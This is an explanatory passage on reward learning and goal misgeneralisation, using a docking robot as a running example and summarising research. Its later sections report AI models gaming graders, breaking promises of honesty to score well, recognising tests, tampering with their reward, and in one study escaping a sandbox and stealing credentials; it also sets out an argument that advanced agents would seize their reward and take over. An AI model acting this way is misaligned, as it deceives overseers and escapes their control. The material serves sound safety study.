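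Changing the environment can make a harmless ambiguity in the reward serious. Suppose the robot's final move hits the plate 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss averages 0.8, and so does a reward of 0 for a hit and 4 for a miss. Both lead to the same behaviour, so watching an expert can't distinguish them, although a robot that sees its own rewards could after one miss. If new wheels make every move a hit, the averages become 1 and 0, and a robot with the second reward function has no reason to dock. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones. If the data determine only average rewards, and rewards can depend on where a move ends, the learned averages for the changed moves could be anything.

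Restricting the form of the reward removes some of the ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if the reward depends only on the state and the available actions have sufficiently different effects, an expert's behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. However, the designer must be right to assume that only the state matters.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

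The rows about experts assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, where the planner includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, and any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

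For example, suppose somebody steers the robot to its plate by remote control. They may want it to dock and be good at steering. They may want to keep it off the plate but always pick the worst action for doing so. Or they may want nothing and press the buttons out of habit. Moving the plate to the south wall doesn't separate these explanations, because the person who always picks the worst action will steer there too.

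Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, does not single out the intended one. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so "wants to dock and steers well" is hardly simpler than "wants not to dock and steers as badly as possible". The explanation from habit can be simpler than both, because it only has to describe the behaviour. This part of the argument is semi-formal, since the length of a description depends on the language, but another reasonable language is unlikely to make the intended explanation the simplest.

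The observer therefore has to make an assumption about the person's rationality that they cannot check against the person's behaviour. A designer can safely assume that people don't always do the opposite of what they want, but subtler errors in the assumption are more dangerous in practice. Many methods assume that people make mistakes at random, but human mistakes are often systematic. For example, someone who always forgets a shortcut will seem to prefer the longer route.

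A current sensor avoids this problem because its reading doesn't depend on anybody's planning, but human ratings partly reintroduce it. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers agents that learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People tend to choose the clip in which the agent is heading somewhere good, and the learner can wrongly treat the places along the way as rewarding in themselves. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that learned from such choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

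Even a slight confusion of means with ends can produce the worst possible behaviour. In Van Roy's example, an agent repeatedly waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of 20. If the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, a full round appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step. One remedy is to model people's choices between clips as depending on both the rewards in a clip and the value of the state where it ends, so that the learner can distinguish reward from value.

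### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Learning the wrong goal matters most when the agent is good at reaching it. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this in trained neural networks.

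Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels with different obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Training had prepared the agent for new obstacles and enemies, but because the coin's position never varied, the rewards did not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end.

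A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But the coin is often in the agent's path, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. Better obstacle avoidance could explain the 3.6-point difference. Someone who looked only at the success rate could therefore mistake the agent's failure for partial success.

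Varying the coin's position in training greatly reduced the problem, even when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to pursue them everywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

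In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards didn't distinguish colour from shape, so we can't call this choice right or wrong without knowing which one the designer cared about.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's two parts, one that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic valued the spot just before the wall most, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals. The critic does much the same job as the mountain car agent's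 utility model, so a planner using this critic would probably have stopped at the wall.

### When the evidence was there all along

An agent sometimes learns the wrong goal even when its training data distinguish that goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that gained a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 for each collision with the monsters chasing it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Preferring shields had worked well enough in the short training episodes, even though only apples were rewarded. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake.

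Another of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it and collected repeated penalties. The agent could observe the penalties, but its training hadn't taught it to use them to decide whether to keep following the expert. A robot that assigns probabilities to several possible goals would have used the penalties to revise those probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a network until its behaviour scores well, which doesn't necessarily give the network a way to revise its goal afterwards.

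It also doesn't leave tied goals tied. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified learner that chooses among fixed policies. Let $w_i$ be the share of the time it uses policy $i$, and let training adjust these shares by following the gradient of average reward. If two policies both earn the highest training reward $r^*$ and the average over all policies is $\bar r$, their relative shares change as

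$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1-w_2)(r^*-\bar r).$$

The policy with the larger share therefore gains on the other for as long as some worse policy keeps the average below $r^*$. This learner drifts towards whichever of "plate" and "corner" had the larger share at the start, whereas Bayes' rule leaves them at even odds after any number of dockings. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to tend to learn goals that are simpler to recognise or offer more frequent progress. The right-hand end of a level probably has both advantages over a small coin.

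### The same failure in language models

Language models can pick up an unintended goal from examples alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a computer evaluating arithmetic expressions with exactly two unknowns. In every example, the computer asked at least one question to get the missing values before answering. When they then asked Gopher for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

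*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, August 2026) describes a close counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers and compared them with models trained on shuffled answers.

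| Model | Accuracy after shuffled training | Accuracy after "always A" training | Share of A answers after "always A" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 82% | 31% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 67% | 26% | 99% |

Guessing would score 25%. Larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy under the same training, so the failure isn't inevitable. But size alone didn't predict which models would fail.

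Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters often reached the right number in its reasoning and then chose a wrong option, usually A, so lost mathematical ability does not fully explain the models' errors. A check of the final number in the reasoning found this on 19% of questions, while another language model acting as judge found it on 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were close to zero after shuffled training.

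The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On a 50-question general knowledge test, the smaller Qwen model's share of A answers rose from 27% to 77%. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers corrected some models, but in two of its three training runs, the smaller Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time on the general knowledge test. It's therefore safer to separate the goals from the beginning than to correct a model later, and a designer who does retrain a model should test it outside the training subject.

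Barzdukas and colleagues built a more extreme case. They taught a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered it from 40% to 0% on the same questions labelled B. Training had selected Alice, whose refusals were never penalized because no training questions were labelled B. The experiment shows that successful training can make behaviour worse elsewhere, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens, because the researchers put the two characters in by hand.

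### Making the goals disagree

To help avoid these failures, the designer can list the goals that fit the rewards given so far and find situations in which those goals would produce different rewards. The designer then makes sure the agent meets those situations and receives correct rewards there, and records any goals that the rewards still don't distinguish.

The designer can start the list with whatever stayed the same in every successful run. In the experiments above, this was a location, a colour, a guide, the length of an episode or the position of an answer. The designer should also add intermediate steps, such as keys and ladders, and the reward signal itself, which needs separate treatment. If a lamp hangs in the north corner and the plate is a flat piece of metal, the list for the docking robot might contain four goals. The table gives the correct reward under each.

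| Where the robot stops | On the plate | In the north corner | Under the lamp | On any metal sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the plate, now by the south wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In the north corner, without the plate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| On a steel tray by the east wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The south wall and the empty corner divide the goals in the same way, so testing both adds confidence but doesn't separate any more goals. The tray is necessary because no other test separates the plate from other metal sheets. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 by the south wall and 0 on the tray. If rewards are 90% reliable and all the goals started out equally probable, the plate is now 9 times as probable as each of its three rivals, which gives it a probability of 75%. If both tests are repeated with the same results, that rises to 96%. The corner and the lamp are still equally probable, but this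 doesn't matter as long as both are less probable than the plate.

When the candidate goals are explicit formulas, a computer can search for cases where they rank the options differently. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. She dislikes stops, high prices and night flights, with weights of −5, −1 and −3. She has always chosen expensive non-stop night flights because every alternative had a stop. Weights of −5, +1 and +2 explain those choices equally well. If the assistant learns these weights, offering Alice two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at a price of 8, would reveal the error. Her own weights score the flights −4 and −11, so she would choose the day flight, while the assistant's weights score them 4 and 10, favoring the night flight.

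Researchers have automated this kind of search for robots too. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the learner choose the changes to the environment that will best distinguish between the rewards that are still plausible. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), Larian, Lin and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. Their method therefore chooses a set of complementary environments, then decides what to ask in each. With the same amount of feedback, it produced better behaviour in new environments than spreading the questions evenly.

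The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. In an example from the same paper, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most when there were five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration shows that the chosen action beats every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between pairs of runs narrowed it down more than demonstrations did.

### How often the agent must meet these situations

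One docking by the south wall makes a large difference to a learner that keeps odds, but it may hardly affect a neural network that learns by maximising average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose the plate is somewhere new in 1% of training runs, and each run earns at most 1. A robot that always drives to the north corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the robot is within 0.02 of the best possible average score, it can end with a robot that still always drives to that corner.

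In three maze tasks, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until enough of the levels separated that goal from the intended one. The share needed was about 10% of levels in two tasks and about 1% in the third. A designer can use these figures, along with the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun, as a starting range, but they don't establish a safe minimum for a new task.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary, a program that selects levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the best achievable reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets. A robot that seeks the corner has zero regret when the plate is there and regret of up to 1 when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing rooms where the plate has moved. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum can't pursue the wrong goal in any level the adversary can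 choose.

In practice, the strongest adversary had access to the best achievable reward in every level, and it prevented the failure even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Outside a simple maze, people usually don't know that reward. When the adversary had to estimate it from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on a task with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance in the levels that distinguished the goals, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there.

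The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels. If the designer had coded "docked" as the coordinates of the north corner, moving the plate would only reinforce the wrong goal. Someone should therefore check the rewards in separating situations by hand, especially since these are the ones the designer is least likely to have considered when writing the reward.

### Keeping a record of what remains tied

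Some disagreements are too expensive or dangerous to test. The designer can then keep every goal that still fits, and plan with all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option $x$ whose worst-case loss is smallest:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of rewards that fit the feedback and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. Suppose the robot finds the plate by the south wall for the first time and has never separated "plate" from "corner". Driving to either place loses 1 if the other goal is right. If stopping to ask the designer costs 0.1 in lost time, its worst-case loss is 0.1, so the robot asks.

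The minimum is also worth recording. If it is small, the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for this job, and if it is large, the designer needs more feedback before using the robot. The calculation can make the designer too cautious, because it gives a far-fetched goal as much weight as a likely one.

### Rivals that nobody listed

The procedure fails when the agent's actual goal is missing from the list. Suppose the robot has learned to seek the hum of the charger, and whoever moves the plate always moves the charger with it. Every test in the table then gives equal support to "hum" and "plate". The calculated probability of "plate" still rises to 96%, because the calculation only compares the four goals the designer listed.

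Shah and colleagues regard choosing rewards that single out the intended goal as a core difficulty, because many things stay fixed throughout any training. They imagine an assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurants, when the intended goal was to meet wherever she preferred. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the test cases.

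An adversary doesn't need a list of goals, but it can only vary what its simulator can vary. In the maze tasks, when no training level separated the goals, the adversary succeeded only if it could edit levels to separate them. In a simulator without sound, it could never separate the plate from the hum. Instructions can also help. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's words, alongside demonstrations, to work out which features matter, so "park on the plate" could rule out the hum even if nobody had thought of the hum. According to the paper, though, language is often too ambiguous to rely on alone.

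Time is especially hard to vary in training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that treats tasks differently depending on the year they mention. Training it on tasks from 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. If such a model were retrained only as problems appeared, it would always underperform on the next year's tasks.

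Another safeguard is to train several networks on the same data and have the agent ask a person when the networks disagree. This also needs no list, but it works only if the networks learn different goals. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, agents trained from different random starts consistently made the same mistake, so a group of them would have run past the coin without asking.

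## Keeping the agent aimed at the outcome and not at the reward signal

The goal "get a reward of 1" fits whatever reward the robot receives, so moving the plate can't rule it out as an alternative to "be on the plate".

Sensor faults are evidence that the reward tracks the sensor's reading and not whether the robot is docked. Suppose the robot compares two explanations of its rewards. Under "plate", the reward reports whether the robot is docked, and is correct 90% of the time. Under "reading", the reward always matches what the current sensor shows. A short circuit then gives the robot a 1 while it is undocked in the aisle. This had a probability of 0.1 under "plate" and 1 under "reading", so the odds shift by 10 to 1 towards "reading". Each correct reward also favours "reading", but only slightly. Twenty in a row have a probability of 0.12 under "plate" and 1 under "reading", which shifts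 the odds by about 8 to 1.

If an engineer notices the fault and changes the reward to 0, the reward now comes from the engineer instead of the sensor, and the goal "get a high number from the engineer" fits all the data. More accurate rewards can't rule this goal out, so the designer has to change how the agent uses rewards.

### The argument that capable agents will act on the reading

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued from six premises in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably come to pursue the reward signal instead of the outcome it is meant to measure, with catastrophic results. Cohen and Hutter's summary in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees the number through a camera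 and receives it as reward.

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where reward comes from. It will therefore consider both "reward is the number on the box" and "reward is the number the camera sees".
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and investigates when the answer is worth the cost.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
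4. Testing is cheap under both hypotheses. The agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it then receives the number on the paper, the box hypothesis is false.
5. Taking control of the reading is possible, because an agent with enough kinds of action can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

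The first four premises imply only that the agent will act on the reading, and the last two imply that this is dangerous. An agent that aims to keep a 1 in view of the camera for ever can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on the agent's planning horizon. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and it assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can gain an extra 0.4 on every later step. With 10 steps left, the expected gain is 0.04, less than the 0.6 it would give up. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 4, so the test is worthwhile. The fourth premise therefore fails for an agent with a short horizon, but such an agent is useless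 for long projects.

The third premise also depends on the agent's experience. For a program that has seen only chess positions, "reward comes from checkmate" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer and a memory cell that stores the result. A robot that works among people and machines needs a model of the physical world anyway, so the second kind of hypothesis adds little complexity.

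Critics mostly reject the first premise, or at least Cohen and his co-authors' reading of it. They accept that a capable agent could work out where reward comes from, but deny that it would necessarily try to maximise reward. A person can know that a drug would be intensely pleasant and still refuse it. This objection is strongest for agents that don't plan with an explicit reward.

### Treating reward as evidence

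*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes that an agent use reward to learn its goal instead of treating reward as the goal. Wireheading means an agent taking control of its own reward sensor. The paper distinguishes the reward a judge would give on seeing the true state of the world from the reward that reaches the agent. For the docking robot, the first is an engineer's verdict and the second is the sensor reading, and tampering makes them differ.

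An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward that reaches it, so it gains from tampering. An agent with a hand-written utility function over states does not, but then somebody has to write the function. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead assigns a probability $C(u)$ to each of several possible utility functions $u$, and uses the reward to work out which one is right. To score an action $a$, the agent averages the utility of the result over everything it is unsure of:

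$$V(a)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_{r} B(r\mid s)\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r),$$

where $B$ is the world model's prediction of the next state $s$ and the reward $r$.

On its own, this changes nothing. Once the agent has seen reward $r$ in state $s$, only utility functions with $u(s)=r$ remain possible, so the expected utility is again $r$. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the consequence with a chess program that is unsure whether it should win or lose.

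| Possible goal | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is good | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can lose on purpose and alter its sensor to read 1. In a lost position, a reading of 1 is consistent only with the goal "losing is good", so the probability of that goal rises to 1. This plan has a value of 1, while the neutral position is worth 0. The program therefore tampers with its evidence until the less likely but easier goal looks certain.

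The solution is to restrict the agent to actions for which its two sets of beliefs agree. For every state that an action might lead to, and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The left side is how likely the agent thinks it is to receive that reward. The right side is how likely the reward should be, given what the agent believes about its goal. With the altered sensor, a reading of 1 in the lost position has probability 1 under the world model but only 1/3 under the beliefs about the goal, so the constraint rules the plan out. Losing with an unaltered sensor satisfies the constraint, but its value is $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the program prefers the neutral position.

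The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, $C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)/C(r\mid s)$. To find the belief that the agent expects to hold afterwards, multiply by $B(r\mid s)$ and add up over all rewards. Under the constraint, $B(r\mid s)$ cancels the denominator and leaves $C(u)$. The value of an action becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which no longer contains the reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by altering it. It can still learn. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

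They also tried the method in a toy world with five situations and four kinds of sensor: accurate, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. The reinforcement learning agent always chose a sensor stuck at the highest reward. In most settings of the experiment, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

The method has a practical advantage because the designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering. However, the two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensor is accurate. In the toy world, two well-chosen situations with an accurate sensor were enough to ensure this. Neural networks would satisfy the equation only approximately, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how much error the method can tolerate. The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The method removes only the incentive to tamper, so an accidental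 short circuit could still mislead the robot.

### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that learns its goal while acting on it can also influence which goal it learns, even if all its sensors are accurate. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1, because the banking goal is easier to satisfy.

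If the child knows that its mother will answer "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it expects to end up with. Let $h_m$ be the agent's history so far, $h$ a complete history and $\pi$ the agent's policy. Then

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\;\mathbb E[R\mid h]$$

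must be the same for every $\pi$, where $\mathbb E[R\mid h]$ is the average of the reward functions that the agent considers possible after $h$.

Uninfluenceability is a stronger requirement. The goal must depend only on facts about the world, $\mu$, that the agent's actions can't change, and experience can only reveal those facts:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives a 50% chance of "banker". But it is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the goal.

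Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid world. The agent starts between the money and the stethoscope, with the father one square away and the mother two. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal is defined as whatever the mother would say, and judged both by that goal.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
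|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor"; the agent knows this | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor"; the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows the mother's answer, but the answer counts only once the agent has heard it, so the agent takes a detour that lowers its reward by 0.4 whichever career is right. In the second case, the agent avoids asking because the answer would replace an even chance at the banker's goal with the certainty of the doctor's goal. It expects a reward of 4.9 but gets −0.1.

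An unriggable process prevents the first kind of failure. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with such a process never chooses a policy that is certain to be worse under every goal it might learn. But the agent may still reverse its goal. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it scores by losing, which is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable because each goal still has a probability of one half.

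Everitt and Hutter's constraint leaves a similar gap. If "winning is good" and "losing is good" are equally likely, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 satisfies it, because both readings still have a probability of one half. Their theorem implies that the agent gains nothing from the swap in a single step, but an agent that can act again later might.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write the number itself. Forging the note gains it nothing if its goal is instead to maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Similarly, the docking robot's goal could be the one its engineer would have chosen if the robot had been switched off. This requires a model of the engineer and a precise definition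 of "chosen". It also conflicts with correcting the robot later, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent trained with reward need not come to pursue reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would choose the reward for eating a pizza over the pizza. The training methods Turner has in mind use reward to adjust the agent's network, so that whatever the agent did before a high reward becomes more likely. The agent itself never uses reward in its calculations. It may then come to pursue pizza, or anything else that led to reward in training. The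 CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin to the end of the level although this earned it nothing, fits this account.

An agent can therefore exploit a faulty reward without wanting reward. Suppose a metal doorsill touches the docking robot's contacts and makes the current sensor read positive. A robot that crosses the sill in training gets a reward of 1 and will learn to go back. It might have learned only to seek doorsills, without representing the sensor at all. If an engineer insulates the sill and the robot learns that the sill no longer gives a reading, a robot that seeks doorsills will keep going there, while one that seeks the reading will look for another way to get it. Both exploited the same fault, but only the second is likely to exploit new ones.

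Turner's 2023 note limits the argument to policy gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO, which mostly excludes planning agents. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, reports the essayist Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The boundary is also uncertain, because a network trained without a planner can learn to plan internally, and an unfamiliar video game rewards an agent for finding out what scores points and then pursuing it. Whether reward is the target of an explicit planner depends on what the planner scores.

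| What the planner scores | What it aims at |
|---|---|
| A predicted reward reading | The signal, by construction |
| Predicted states, using a fixed function that the designer wrote | The outcome that the function describes |
| Predicted observations, using a reward model fitted to past rewards | Whatever the model relies on, which could be the plate or the reading |
| Predicted states, using probabilities over several possible goals | The outcome, if the agent can't profit by altering the evidence |

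Active inference agents that treat reward as a preferred observation belong in the first row, so their designers can't rely on Turner's argument for reassurance. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of very general reinforcement learning agents, includes a case in which the agent can get more reward by taking over the reward signal than by following the rules.

If the reward model in the third row takes the current sensor as an input, it can predict reward perfectly by copying the sensor's reading, and very probably will. Training the model on camera images alone removes this shortcut, although false rewards at the doorsill would still teach it to predict reward at doorsills. It also makes learning harder, because the model has to recognise a docked robot from pictures.

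An agent might also tamper with the program that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this with a 1954 experiment in which an electrode directly stimulated the pleasure centre of rats' brains. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges possible futures with the reward function it has now. The agent then has no reason to rewrite the program so that it always returns 1, because the present program still gives 0 to a robot that is off the plate. The method protects the reward function but doesn't ensure that it is a good one. If the present program only reads the electric current sensor, a short circuit scores as well as docking does.

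### What language models have done

Large language models add a complication because they learn about reward and AI training from text before anyone trains them with rewards, so they can have the concept from the start. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores their answers, and they often reward hack, meaning they find unintended ways to score well. For example, a model might write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This behavior alone doesn't show whether the model cares about the score.

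In a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments, models that learned to exploit the grading also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompts that the exploits are acceptable, partly prevented this. It reduces the gap between the instructions and what the grader rewards.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment rose when models began reward hacking, but not in runs where they never learned to hack. Inoculation prompts brought misalignment scores close to those of the models that never hacked. Training models on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour did not protect them in this way, although the models came to express that belief, even under adversarial questioning.

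Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pursue the score itself by changing what the models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. A model that pursues the score should behave according to whichever preference its documents give the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because models sometimes recognise the test and choose the answer they think the evaluators want.

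The researchers applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
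| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Their sensitivity to differences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to everything in the documents. In a separate test, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to hack rewards raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

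This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards, but it doesn't establish that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The promise task also doesn't meet Turner's test, because breaking the promise completes the task.

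In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production environments they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning strongly emphasised satisfying the grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

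Yet the same model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaviour wouldn't raise its score, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. This supports Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's claim that a capable agent acts on the score, but not their claim that it secures its reward for ever. Because the environments were deliberately faulty, the experiment shows what careless training could produce, but not how often ordinary training produces it. The experiment also shows that good behaviour in tests without a visible grader is weak evidence that a model is safe.

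Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of an AI takeover. A related concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than real help, which teaches them to game their graders. The o3 and Anthropic experiments support the concern about gaming, but they don't measure the risk of a takeover.

Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company is adding tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, and is fixing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour.

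## Testing a learned goal before planning with it

A planner that scores outcomes instead of sensor readings still needs accurate scores. The usual check is to hold back part of the training data, predict its rewards and average the errors. A low average error proves little, because the planner searches for high scores rather than picking outcomes at random. An outcome can score highly either because it is good or because the learned goal overrates it.

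### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose the docking robot has many possible plans, with true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The learned goal scores 999 plans in every 1,000 correctly. The remaining plan ends on a metal doorsill and is worth 0, but the learned goal scores it 1. The average error over all plans is only 0.001.

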